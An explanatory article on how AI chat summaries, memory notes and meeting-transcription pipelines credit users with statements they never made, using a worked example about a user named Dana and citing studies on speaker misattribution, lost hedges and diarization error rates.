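# How AI systems attribute to users things they never said

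## What counts as misattributing a statement to a user

An AI system misattributes a statement when it credits a user with an opinion, accusation, fact or instruction that the user never expressed. This can happen when a chatbot rephrases a user's view before answering it, when meeting software summarizes a discussion, or when an assistant keeps notes about a user for later conversations. Misattribution differs from the better-known failure in which a chatbot gets a fact about the world wrong, because the false claim is about what a particular person said or thinks.

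The evidence for or against such a claim is usually a transcript, the written record of who said what and in which order. Typed chats produce one automatically. For a meeting, software has to turn sound into text and work out who spoke when, which is called diarization. In the transcript a chat model reads, role labels mark whether each stretch of text comes from the user, the model, a tool or the developer. A memory entry is a stored note about a user that a model typically extracts from one conversation and receives in later ones.

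### A question that became an accusation

A hypothetical user, Dana, writes to an assistant, "My manager has moved my deadline twice. Could it be because I complained about overtime?" The assistant replies, "It might be retaliation." Dana answers, "I'm not sure." A model then summarizes the conversation in one line: "Dana accuses her manager of retaliation."

| Words in the summary | Nearest words in the conversation | What changed |
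|---|---|---|
| "accuses" | Dana: "Could it be because...?" | A question became a charge |
| "her manager" | Dana: "My manager" | Nothing |
| "retaliation" | The assistant: "It might be retaliation" | The speaker changed, and "might" disappeared |

Dana's only response to the idea of retaliation was "I'm not sure", and it was omitted. She had asked about a cause, which is different from asking about retaliation. A manager who hears a complaint about overtime might push a deadline back to spare someone the extra hours. The answer to Dana's question would then be yes, even though there was no retaliation.

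### Source, content and attitude

An attribution is a statement that a named person said, believes, wants or did something. Newell, Margolin and Ruths, in *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News*, follow earlier linguists in dividing it into a source, the content, and a cue phrase such as "said" or "according to". They also count reports of intentions and attitudes as attributions, such as "Sally plans to run for president" and "She disapproved of the deal".

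The cue phrase matters because it shows what attitude the source takes to the content. *Attribution and its annotation in the Penn Discourse TreeBank* (Prasad, Dinesh and colleagues, 2006), which describes a scheme for marking up Wall Street Journal articles, sorts these attitudes by verb. People can assert things (say, claim), believe them (think, expect), know or regret them, or want, promise or order them. Some verbs also commit the writer to the truth of the content. "Dana knows that her manager retaliated" presents the retaliation as fact and says that Dana knows about it.

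An error can sit in any one part while the rest stays right:

- **Source.** "Dana said it might be retaliation" keeps the content and the "might" but names the wrong speaker.
- **Content.** "Dana asked whether her complaint about holidays was the reason" has the right person asking something she did not ask.
- **Attitude.** "Dana says her manager moved the deadline because she complained about overtime" turns asking into asserting.

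The one-line summary of Dana's chat gets all three wrong.

Negation makes it harder to tell what a speaker believes. "I don't think it's a main consideration", an example from Prasad and colleagues, ordinarily means that the speaker thinks it is not one. "I'm not sure" leaves the question open, so the summary "Dana denies that her manager retaliated" would misattribute as badly as one saying that she accuses her manager of it.

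An AI system can also keep the content of a user's statement but lose the user's attitude towards it, such as doubt. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compress sets of eight notes into 25 words, as a memory system might. One note in each set contained a claim marked as doubtful in brackets, with a phrase such as "(unconfirmed)". The compressed version stated that claim as fact 28% of the time, kept the doubt 21% of the time, and omitted the claim the rest of the time. The 25-word limit was deliberately harsh, so the percentages describe a stress test more than everyday use.

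Engineers also use "attribution" in a different sense. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), a generated sentence counts as attributable if identified sources support it, regardless of who wrote those sources. The definition covers only sentences that express a complete proposition, so the paper leaves the treatment of questions to future work, suggesting that evaluators might check what a question presupposes. Dana's question presupposes that she complained about overtime, so "Dana said she had complained about overtime" is a fair report. She left open whether the complaint had anything to do with the deadline.

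### Tests for quotation, paraphrase and inference

A quotation presents a speaker's exact words, so **it must occur word for word in a turn by that speaker.** A search of the whole transcript would find "It might be retaliation", but the sentence is in the assistant's turn, so it can't be quoted as Dana's. The wording must be exact because, as the *Quotation* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, replacing a quoted word with a synonym can make a true sentence false. For example, "'Bachelor' has eight letters" becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor". Likewise, a record that quotes Dana as writing "I'm uncertain" is false, however close that is to Dana's meaning.

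The entry also describes mixed quotation, in which a reporter's own sentence includes a few of the speaker's words in quotation marks. Newspapers use this form constantly, but it is easy to get wrong. If Dana never said "retaliation", the sentence *Dana asked whether this was "retaliation"* looks careful but attributes the assistant's word to her.

A paraphrase uses other words, but it must follow from what the speaker said, at the same strength. It may leave things out. "Dana said her manager had moved her deadline" is still a paraphrase even though it omits the overtime. But following logically is not enough. *Weak speech reports* (Abreu Zavaleta, 2018) gives the example of Anna, who says that Bob and Carla passed the exam. One can report her as having said that Carla passed, but not that either Carla passed or pandas are cute, although that also follows from her statement. A paraphrase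 must therefore also stay within what the speaker raised.

"The same strength" means the same degree of commitment. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes evaluation questions about whether a summary drops hedges such as "may", whether it keeps "possible" distinct from "likely" and "certain", and whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact. An attribution can also understate a user's commitment. Dana stated flatly that the deadline had moved twice, so "Dana suspects her deadline has moved" makes her sound less sure than she was.

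An inference is a conclusion about a speaker that goes beyond what the speaker said. **It must be labelled as an inference.** Hedging is not enough, because a reader of "Dana may suspect her manager" cannot tell who is drawing the conclusion or from what. "Dana asked whether her complaint was the reason; the assistant infers that she suspects her manager" makes both clear. A labelled inference may still be wrong, but readers won't mistake it for something the speaker said. Unlabelled inferences can look authoritative. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports that models answering questions about documents added confident descriptions of speakers' intentions with no basis in the text. Such an addition is a circumstantial inference when the conversation makes it plausible but does not state it.

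Philosophers of language have a serious objection to distinguishing paraphrase from inference this strictly. Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, show that ordinary speakers accept "A said that p" for reports that differ greatly from A's words. If a professor is asked whether Alice passed and answers, "I didn't fail any students", we readily report that he said Alice passed. They argue that reporters fit a report to its audience, using what they know about the speaker and the listeners, so no general rule about meaning determines which reports are true.

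This seems right as an account of English, but the paraphrase test is deliberately stricter than ordinary usage. The professor's listener asked the question and can fill in the missing premise, that Alice was one of his students. Someone who opens a summary or a memory entry months later may not know such a premise, and the model that wrote it had no information about who that reader would be. If a report needs an extra premise to get from the speaker's words to the reported claim, it is safer to treat the claim as an inference and show the premise.

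Banning inference outright, though, can reject answers that people consider faithful. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave a model a checklist for grading answers drawn from several passages. One check, which prohibited conclusions and causal links beyond what the source directly supports, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 answers that human annotators had accepted as faithful. People want some synthesis from these systems, and a system can provide it without attributing it to Dana by labelling it as inference.

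Another check is how the speaker would react. According to Capone (2010), in *On the social practice of indirect reports*, a fair paraphrase is one the original speaker would approve and not dispute. Dana would surely dispute the accusation. Her reaction is good evidence of what she meant, but people forget and change their minds, so the words she used have to be checked against the transcript.

### Faithful is different from true

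A generated text is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used news summaries to distinguish faithfulness from factual truth. In one example, a model's summary of an article about a London mayoral election added the year "2016", which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, and they argue for tolerating such additions where background knowledge makes a better summary. But more than 90% of the material that models of the time added from outside the articles was wrong.

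The argument for tolerance is reasonable for a summary of events, but not for a sentence that attributes a statement to someone. Suppose Dana's new deadline falls on a Friday and she never mentions the day. "The new deadline is a Friday" is true, but "Dana said the new deadline is a Friday" is false. The same holds for the more serious claim of retaliation. If emails later proved that the manager had been punishing Dana all along, the summary would still be wrong to say that she alleged it.

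An attribution can also be correct when the statement itself is false. If Dana misremembers and her manager moved the deadline only once, "Dana said her manager moved her deadline twice" is still a correct attribution. A system that silently changed "twice" to "once" would give the right number but misreport what Dana said. Checking a summary's facts therefore cannot replace checking it against the conversation.

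### Hard cases

**Sarcasm.** Suppose Dana had written, "Moved it twice. So considerate." The words "so considerate" would pass the quotation test, but "Dana finds her manager considerate" would be plainly wrong. Cappelen and Lepore discuss a listener who says of an awful talk, in a heavily sarcastic tone, "That was, like, really good." They hold that others may report that he said he didn't like the talk much, and that he could truthfully deny having said it was good. Typed text has no tone of voice, so the sarcastic reading usually rests on a guess about Dana. A record can quote her words and label the sarcasm as an interpretation.

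Their treatment of indirect speech also raises a harder possibility for the main example, that Dana's question was a polite accusation. A father who asks his daughter, home two hours after curfew, "Do you know what time it is?" may not be asking the time. But this reading of Dana's question is hard to defend, because when the assistant suggested the accusation, she replied that she was not sure. The reading would be more plausible if she had answered "Exactly," though even that would have endorsed only the assistant's hedged wording, "might be".

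Quoting part of a hypothetical can misattribute a belief. If Dana writes "If I thought this was retaliation, I'd go to HR", quoting only "I thought this was retaliation" passes the word-for-word test but reverses her position. Prasad and colleagues use a feature called determinacy to mark contexts, such as conditionals, that cancel an attribution. Newell and colleagues instead tell their annotators to mark hypothetical attributions as valid, partly to keep finding attributions separate from detecting hypotheticals. That is sensible for building a dataset, but software that only found attributions would pass on Dana's hypothetical belief alongside her real ones.

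**Someone else's view.** If Dana writes, "My colleague says it's retaliation", she claims only that her colleague said so. A correct report keeps both layers of attribution by saying that Dana says a colleague calls it retaliation. Newell and colleagues leave such nested attributions out of their corpus, partly because they are harder to model. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found related losses of attribution with a single layer, including a senator's opinion at a hearing that was presented as an uncontested statement about TikTok.

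If Dana had ignored the assistant's suggestion and asked for help with an email, it would be unclear whether her silence meant agreement. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that in a cooperative conversation, people are entitled by default to assume that a silent listener has not rejected what was said. He makes exceptions for cases where objecting would be burdensome or rude, or where the matter is too trivial. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, argues that this view's faults come from its distance from the actual world. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, gives cases in which silence conveys dissent even though none of Goldberg's exceptions applies.

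The dispute matters less for chat records than it first seems. Goldberg himself denies that silence is a speech act, so even on his account "Dana agreed that it was retaliation" presents an expectation about her as something she did. Klieber also distinguishes literal silence, when a person says nothing, from passing over one point while talking about another, and reads Goldberg as concerned with the first. Chat users nearly always do the second, because they take the part of a long reply they need and move on. A record can therefore state at most that the assistant suggested it was retaliation and Dana did not respond to the suggestion.

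## How written summaries change what a speaker said

A summary can misattribute a statement even when the transcript has every word correct and under the right name. Summarizing a conversation typically involves choosing which turns to keep, combining them into fewer sentences, and changing "I" and "you" to "she" and "the assistant". A language model doesn't carry out these steps one after another, but each can introduce a different kind of false attribution.

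*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in summaries of chats between people and an AI assistant. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, summarize 200 conversations of four or more turns from a public dataset, with instructions to be faithful and concise. Two annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error, and the researchers resolved disagreements. After removing eight poor-quality items, they reported that 70.3% of the remaining 192 summaries contained at least one hallucination, which they defined as adding or altering something, reordering the turns or crediting the wrong speaker. This count would include a slip as small as "roasted potato and beet salad" for "roasted beets and potato salad", and it covers errors about the assistant's statements as well as the user's.

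### Selecting turns

Ramnath and colleagues found that Llama's summaries skipped at least one turn in 29.7% of cases, not counting turns that contained only greetings. The missing turns came mostly from the middle of the conversation. When the annotators counted any missing detail, the figure rose to 73.4%, but summaries are meant to leave out some details.

Leaving things out of a summary is usually legitimate, but a later message can correct or withdraw an earlier one. Suppose Dana had added, a few messages later, "Sorry, it was only once. The other change was my idea." A summary that included her first message but not this one would report her original words accurately while attributing to her a claim she had withdrawn.

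In the original example, a summary might leave out the turn "I'm not sure." It contains no facts about the deadline and seems less important than a word like "retaliation", but a reader who doesn't see it may assume that Dana agreed.

### Merging turns

People in conversation rely on each other's words, so a summarizer sometimes has to attribute to one speaker content that another supplied. Whether this is accurate depends on the reply. If a doctor asks, "Have you taken the tablets every day?" and the patient answers, "Yes", then "The patient said she had taken the tablets every day" is a correct paraphrase, even though nearly all of its content came from the doctor. It would be wrong if she had answered, "I'm not sure". Similarly, if an assistant suggests that Dana's manager is retaliating and she replies, "I'm not sure", a model might still merge the suggestion with Dana's own question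 and write, "Dana asked whether her manager was retaliating". That attributes to her a suspicion that the assistant introduced.

Ramnath and colleagues use the term "speaker misattribution" for summaries that swap the speakers or refer to the wrong one. In their example, a person responds to a recipe with "Sounds very yummy", and the summary says the assistant found it yummy. About 24% of the summaries had at least one hallucination about speakers or turns. This category also includes turns in the wrong order, so speaker misattribution alone affected at most about 24% of the summaries.

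A summary can also misrepresent what a user asked for by getting the order of events wrong. In one of the annotated chats, a person asked for fun shows to watch in the morning, received three suggestions, and then explained that they had meant talk shows. Llama's summary put the preference for talk shows into the original request. Anyone using that summary to judge the assistant would conclude that the assistant had ignored an instruction the user had not yet given. The researchers found many cases of this kind.

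### From first person to third

To replace "I" and "you" with names, a summarizer must work out who each pronoun refers to. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, give an example in which Person 2 says, "Please call me or send e-mail." The summary keeps the request but reverses the roles, so that Person 1 tells Person 2 to call or email.

A third-person report also usually needs a reporting verb, which the transcript doesn't supply. Dana only wrote her question, so whoever summarizes it has to choose between "asks", "says", "suspects" and "accuses", and that choice assigns her an attitude. Choosing the wrong verb is an example of what Ramnath and colleagues call changed meaning, in which a summary alters a word or phrase so that the speaker's meaning changes. Their definition explicitly includes exaggeration and questions rewritten as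 statements. Changed meaning is one of their hallucination categories, and most of these categories each appeared in roughly 15–30% of summaries.

A model can also leave out the reporting verb. "Dana's manager has moved her deadline twice" presents Dana's account as established fact. This is called viewpoint distortion, and it appeared in 20.8% of the summaries. It tended to occur near the beginning, because people often open a chat by explaining why they need help, and the summary repeated their explanation as if it were verified. Viewpoint distortion removes an attribution rather than falsifying one, but it can still seriously mislead readers, who can't tell that the claim comes only from Dana. The researchers consider it acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, for example, a bank customer's conversation with an agent. Some earlier annotators did not count it as an error.

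The summary of Dana's chat could have gone wrong as follows:

| Change | Resulting summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dana asked whether her manager had moved her deadline twice because she complained about overtime. The assistant said it might be retaliation. Dana said she was not sure. | None |
| Drop the last turn | Dana asked whether her manager had moved her deadline twice because she complained about overtime. The assistant said it might be retaliation. | Missed turn |
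| Merge the speakers | Dana asked whether her manager was retaliating over her complaint about overtime. | Speaker misattribution |
| Choose a stronger verb | Dana accuses her manager of retaliation. | Changed meaning |

Each version is a modest edit of the one above it, so someone comparing only neighbouring versions might accept them all. Nobody in the chat made an accusation, so the final sentence also fits the category of extrinsic conversation, in which a summary reports that a speaker said something absent from the conversation. It avoids viewpoint distortion, though, because "accuses" marks the charge as Dana's, whereas "Dana is facing retaliation from her manager" would present it as fact.

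### Inferences that nobody stated

Models have not always made these errors in the same proportions. Before large language models became common, researchers summarized dialogue with smaller models trained for the task, such as BART. Ferracane and colleagues compared these with two language models from 2023, GPT-4 and the much smaller Alpaca-13B, which they gave only a plain request for a summary. The dialogues came from SAMSum, a set of short messenger-style chats written by linguists, and DialogSum, a set of everyday spoken conversations in transcript form. Two fact-checkers with linguistic training marked every part of a summary that distorted the dialogue or had no support in it, and a linguist among the researchers sorted the errors by type.

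About 23% of GPT-4's summaries had an inconsistency. That was a lower rate than the older models had, but an earlier study found a rate below 5% for GPT summaries of news. The two fact-checkers' markings scored 67% on a standard measure of overlap, so what counted as an error depended somewhat on who was checking.

The types of error had changed more than the rate:

| Type of error | BART | GPT-4 and Alpaca |
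|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inference (plausible but unstated), as a share of all errors | 1% | About 38% |
| Misattribution, as a share of referential errors | 5% | 58% |

Referential errors are mistakes about who or what the words refer to. Nearly all of BART's were misinterpreted pronouns, whereas the newer models more often credited a statement or piece of information to the wrong source.

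These are shares of errors, so some of the increase could be due to other mistakes becoming less common, but that cannot explain the first row. If the number of inferences had stayed the same while their share rose from 1% to 38%, the total number of errors would have fallen nearly fortyfold, yet more than 30% of the two newer models' summaries still had at least one error. The newer models were adding inferences that BART had hardly ever added.

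The additions were often about family. When Greg told Betsy that he had to work late and asked her to collect Johnny from kindergarten, GPT-4 called Johnny "their son". In another dialogue, Cameron told Peyton, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home", and the summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter. The researchers find that plausible, but the word "honey" doesn't establish it, since Greg also uses it for Betsy, who is evidently not his daughter.

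### When a plausible inference does harm

There is a good case for allowing some of these additions. Ferracane and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so neither explains. An outside reader doesn't know, so calling him "their son" makes the story easier to follow. If Johnny is actually a nephew, the mistake does little harm in most settings.

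The same researchers point out that inferring that a patient has diabetes because they discussed blood sugar with a doctor would be much more serious. A patient may raise the subject because a parent has diabetes or because one test was borderline. The sentence "Patient reports having diabetes" presents the guess as a statement by the person best placed to know, so a clinician who wasn't in the room has little reason to question it.

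Summarizing a complaint is a further difficulty because the record has to preserve what the person alleged. Someone handling Dana's case would treat an accusation of retaliation very differently from a question about a deadline. If her manager reads the summary, Dana may also have to answer for an accusation she never made.

Plausibility also does little to protect individuals from wrong inferences. A plausible inference is one that fits most people who say similar things, so it tends to be wrong about the exceptions, such as the patient who monitors her blood sugar for some other reason. But a medical history is supposed to show how a patient is an exception.

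Models add motives as well as facts. Ramnath and colleagues use the term "extrinsic context" for explanations that come from outside the conversation, such as saying that a person asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". Extrinsic context and extrinsic conversation both appeared mainly at the end of summaries, where Llama tended to comment on what a speaker was trying to convey. One summary of an exchange about a playlist ended with "implying a misunderstanding". If a reader has time to check only one sentence, the last is probably the best choice.

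### What newer models get wrong

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested models more recent than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024. The models answered questions about 20 written meeting transcripts instead of summarizing them. Software generated up to 200 natural-sounding questions per transcript, using earlier failures to choose which kinds of question to generate next, and another model graded the answers. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. Failures are presumably rarer in ordinary use, because the software searched for questions likely to cause them.

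Multiplying those failure rates by the share of failures in each category gives a rough idea of how often each model made errors that bear on attribution:

| Failure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording turned into a definite claim | 4.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Statement given to the wrong speaker | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Tentative discussion reported as a decision | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
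| Invented tasks or commitments | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Wrong reason for a speaker's position | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The models were tested on different sets of questions, so small differences mean little. Still, GPT-5.2-chat named the wrong speaker far less often than the other two. It did no better than GPT-4.1 at avoiding invented commitments, such as assigning someone a task that the group had only discussed. A colleague may then expect that person to do the work.

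*OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) also found task assignment difficult. A system built on GPT-5.5 named the right person for 69% of tasks at best, although it worked from audio and some of its mistakes will have come from speech recognition. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026), from Cisco, compared summaries of 114 meetings. GPT-5.1 was best at retaining the content but was not significantly more accurate than two smaller models. The study scored accuracy against reference notes drafted by models, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the transcripts.

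People still have an advantage over more recent models in summarizing documents. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for faithfulness and informativeness than summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. But they rated the GPT and Claude summaries as more coherent than the human ones, so readers who take smooth prose as a sign of accuracy will tend to trust the less faithful one.

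### Lost hedges

In the largest category in the table above, the model turns vague wording into a definite claim. Khairy and colleagues call this overconfident paraphrase, and it accounted for 29% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures. When the transcript leaves open what a speaker's "this" or "too great" refers to, the model commits to one reading, and the speaker appears to have taken a clear position. Similarly, reporting a tentative discussion as a decision makes a whole group appear to have taken a clear position.

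Summaries of scientific papers show a similar tendency. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, a 2025 study, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It found that most of the models stated conclusions more broadly than the researchers had, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B (the model in the *DIAL-SUMMER* experiment) did so in 26–73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

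A limit on a scientific result is different from a person's doubt, so these percentages don't carry over to chats. But summaries can lose both for the same reason. "In this sample" and "I'm not sure" take up space without adding to the main claim, so a summarizer that has to be brief can drop either and still produce a sentence that sounds right, as Kwon's compression test showed. The direction of the error is much clearer than its frequency. None of these experiments isolates hedged statements by users in ordinary chats, so it remains uncertain how often a current model would turn Dana's "could it be" into "it is".

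### Disagreement and uneven treatment of speakers

When a summary covers several speakers, leaving one out can attribute to that person a view they never expressed. If four people favour a plan and one argues against it, "The team supported the plan" implies that the objector supported it too. "Four of the five supported the plan" also omits the objection, but it doesn't misrepresent anyone's view.

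Minority views seem to be at particular risk. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed their lives, and asked participants whether they considered their own view a minority one. It then scored how well summaries by various models represented each opinion. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that systems may suppress minority viewpoints even when their summaries are similar in meaning to one another.

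Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, looked for uneven treatment in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Ordinary similarity scores were of little use. In a toy debate about spending money on doughnuts, one common score fell from 0.79 to 0.72 when a summary swapped two speakers' opposing positions, but to 0.62 for a legitimate paraphrase. The researchers therefore had a model extract what each summary attributed to each politician, and compared this with the politician's speech.

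How well the summaries represented speakers depended heavily on when they spoke. Every model tested except GPT-5 represented speakers in the middle of a debate less well than those near the beginning or end, and two small models left out many of the middle speakers entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this gap. Summarizing each speech separately and then combining the results by theme reduced the gap substantially.

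The summaries were also less faithful to speakers of languages with less text online, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations may have already lost some of the meaning. The summaries, especially those by the Claude models, covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others. The difference was mainly that they left out more of what other parties' speakers said. They did not misrepresent those speakers noticeably more often.

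## How speech recognition puts words under the wrong name

The summaries discussed so far started from correct transcripts. When a meeting is recorded, transcription software can put a sentence under the wrong name before a model summarizes the meeting.

### From sound to a named sentence

Most commercial systems use separately trained components to find the words and the speakers, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), who describe Google's work on the problem in *DiarizationLM*. A recording typically passes through six stages:

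| Stage | What it passes on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech detection | The stretches that contain speech | A soft remark disappears |
| Diarization | Start and end times with anonymous labels, such as "Speaker 2" | Two people share a label, or a turn starts late |
| Transcription | Words and their estimated times | Words are wrong, missing or invented |
| Joining | Each word with a speaker label | A word goes to the previous speaker |
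| Naming | Names in place of the labels | A voice gets someone else's name |
| Summary | Sentences about named people | Earlier mistakes become statements about a person |

Many diarization systems tell speakers apart by cutting the speech into short pieces and computing an embedding for each, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Pieces with similar embeddings get the same label. The joining stage then assigns each word to the speaker whose segment overlaps it longest. If no segment overlaps the word, the stage assigns it to the speaker nearest in time. The word times and the speaker times come from different models, so they may not line up.

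The summarizer usually receives only the labelled text, so it can't check the labels against the voices in the recording. Sometimes the wording reveals a mistake, as when one speaker's turn ends with "Good morning, how" and the next begins with "are you?" But "I can finish it by Friday" makes sense from anyone in the meeting, so the wording doesn't show whether the label is right.

### How a small error reverses an answer

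Suppose Dana's manager asks a meeting, "Is everyone okay with dropping the second review?" and Dana answers, "Not okay with me." "Not" takes up the first 0.3 seconds of her answer, but the diarization software places the change of speaker 0.2 seconds late. Most of the word falls in the manager's segment, so the joining stage gives it to the manager, and the transcript has Dana saying "okay with me."

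The transcript shows a stray "Not" after the manager's question, and then Dana saying, "Okay with me." A summarizer could easily treat the stray word as a false start and write, "Dana agreed to drop the second review."

Researchers usually measure such mistakes with the diarization error rate (DER), which compares the time the system got wrong with the time people spent speaking:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{T_{\text{missed}} + T_{\text{false alarm}} + T_{\text{confusion}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

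Missed speech is speech that received no label, a false alarm is a label for speech that didn't occur, and confusion is speech labeled as the wrong speaker. Total speaking time is the sum of how long each person actually spoke. Because the labels are anonymous, the scoring software first matches them to the real speakers in the way that gives the fewest errors.

The word-level diarization error rate (WDER), defined in *Joint Speech Recognition and Speaker Diarization via Sequence Transduction* (2019), counts words instead of seconds:

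$$\text{WDER} = \frac{S_{\text{IS}} + C_{\text{IS}}}{S + C}$$

Here *C* is the number of words transcribed correctly, and *S* is the number that the software replaced with other words. The subscript IS, for "incorrect speaker", limits each count to words attributed to the wrong speaker.

Evaluators often ignore errors close to a true change of speaker, within a margin called a collar. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual-MsASR*, use a collar of half a second. The choice matters for Dana's meeting:

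| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DER without a collar | 0.2 of 5 seconds | 4% |
| DER with a half-second collar | No errors outside the collar | 0% |
| WDER | 1 of 12 words | 8.3% |

A system could therefore get a perfect DER and still record Dana as consenting to something she opposed. WDER counts this mistake but not missing or invented words. If the software had dropped "Not" altogether, the WDER would be zero and Dana would still appear to agree.

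A high diarization error rate (DER) doesn't necessarily mean that many words are under the wrong name. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), a system for body-worn camera recordings had a DER of 44.7%. Missed speech contributed 23.0 percentage points and false alarms 14.0, while speech assigned to the wrong speaker contributed only 7.7.

### Overlap, short replies and shared microphones

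Overlapping speech causes many of the errors. In *Who Spoke What When?*, Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on office meetings with three to seven speakers. They counted a word as an error if it was wrong, missing, invented, under the wrong speaker or more than five seconds out of place. Segments with overlapping speech accounted for about 90% of the errors but also contained three-quarters of the words, so error rates are a fairer comparison. DiCoW, a system that separates diarization from transcription, had an error rate of 29% in overlapping segments and 8% elsewhere.

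Speech recognition can easily lose short replies when people talk over each other. VibeVoice, a transcription system built on a language model, often kept only the dominant speaker's words and left out brief responses from the others. If Dana says "No" while her manager is still talking, the transcript may omit her reply, and a reader may take her apparent silence as consent.

Even without overlap, a "yes" contains little sound to identify a voice by. In live transcription, this particularly affects people who speak rarely. *Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization* (Kwon, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a voice sample every half-second of speech and needs five matching samples before it adds a new speaker. If it doesn't get them within about two seconds, it assigns the words to the most similar speaker already on its list. When a participant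 says only "yes", the transcript can therefore show someone else agreeing.

That rule exists because adding speakers too readily splits one person into several. On a set of online videos, an earlier version of the same system had a DER of only 7.4% but returned 63% too many speakers. Two systems with a fixed maximum number of speakers returned about 45% too few, which means they merged different people.

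Software can often identify people on a call by their accounts when they join from separate devices, but not when they share a microphone in a meeting room. More microphones help. When Tawara and colleagues combined transcripts from several microphones, DiCoW's error rate in the office meetings, ignoring timing, fell from 23.2% to 20.4%. A system designed for multiple microphones had an error rate of 14.5%.

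Accents can add errors in the words themselves. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, by Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, tested a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who spoke Punjabi English. The overall error rate was 10.3%. Of the word substitutions, 32.4% changed the meaning but still made sense in context, so a person checking the transcript would have trouble spotting them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the errors were due to accent.

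### Error rates of current systems

*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on 196.6 hours of phone calls, meetings and videos. The best system, a commercial service from PyannoteAI, had a diarization error rate of 11.2%. The main problem was missed speech. The missed pieces lasted about a third of a second on average and mostly came from the beginnings and ends of longer turns, where Dana's "Not" was.

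The setting can affect accuracy as much as the software does. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports diarization error rates (DERs) from 0.4% to 22% for seven US local government meetings. The highest were in one city's school-committee and subcommittee sessions, where the audio was noisy and people talked over each other. The people who prepared the reference labels started from the software's own output, which probably lowered the measured error rates.

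General-purpose models that accept audio vary even more. Ge and colleagues tested such models on 297 recordings in six languages. Across the systems, speaker confusion rose from 9.1% with two speakers to 25.6% with seven or more. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash had a diarization error rate (DER) below 19% in five languages but 68% in Thai, which the researchers attribute to similar-sounding voices in the Thai videos. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a DER of 59% in Spanish, mostly because it got the timing of speech wrong. Its word error rate, which counts words placed under the wrong speaker but ignores timing, was only 23%.

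### From voices to names

Even perfect diarization produces only anonymous labels. To replace them with names, software can use introductions in the conversation, a list of participants or stored voice samples. In Porada and colleagues' tests of task assignment, a system built on OpenAI models assigned a task to "Bevan" when it had only the audio of a simulated meeting. When it also had its notes from earlier meetings, it chose "Devin". It found the right name, Devon Ashby, only when it also had voice samples and workplace documents.

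The 69% success rate given earlier for this system depended on the extra information. From audio alone, it assigned 49% of tasks to the right person across 238 simulated meetings. A system built on Gemini models had to give the exact name, and the extra information raised its share of correctly assigned tasks from 7% to 63%.

Assistants that remember several meetings also have to recognize the same person each time. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested this on 129 office meetings with 12 speakers, using one microphone per meeting. The error rates below count words that were wrong, missing, extra or placed under the wrong speaker. For the third column, the system also had to give each person the same identity throughout.

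| Service | Errors within a meeting | Errors across meetings | Identities created for 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 33.6% | 36.1% | 14–16 |
| ThyVoice | 35.5% | 34.9% | 14 |
| AssemblyAI | 37.2% | 48.3% | 14 |
| PyannoteAI | 39.5% | 44.8% | 75 |
| OpenAI | 47.2% | 61.1% | 71 |
| Deepgram | 55.1% | 58.7% | 26 |

ThyVoice is the researchers' own product. The other services all relied on PyannoteAI's voice matching to recognize people across meetings, so their results depend on that matching as well as on the services themselves.

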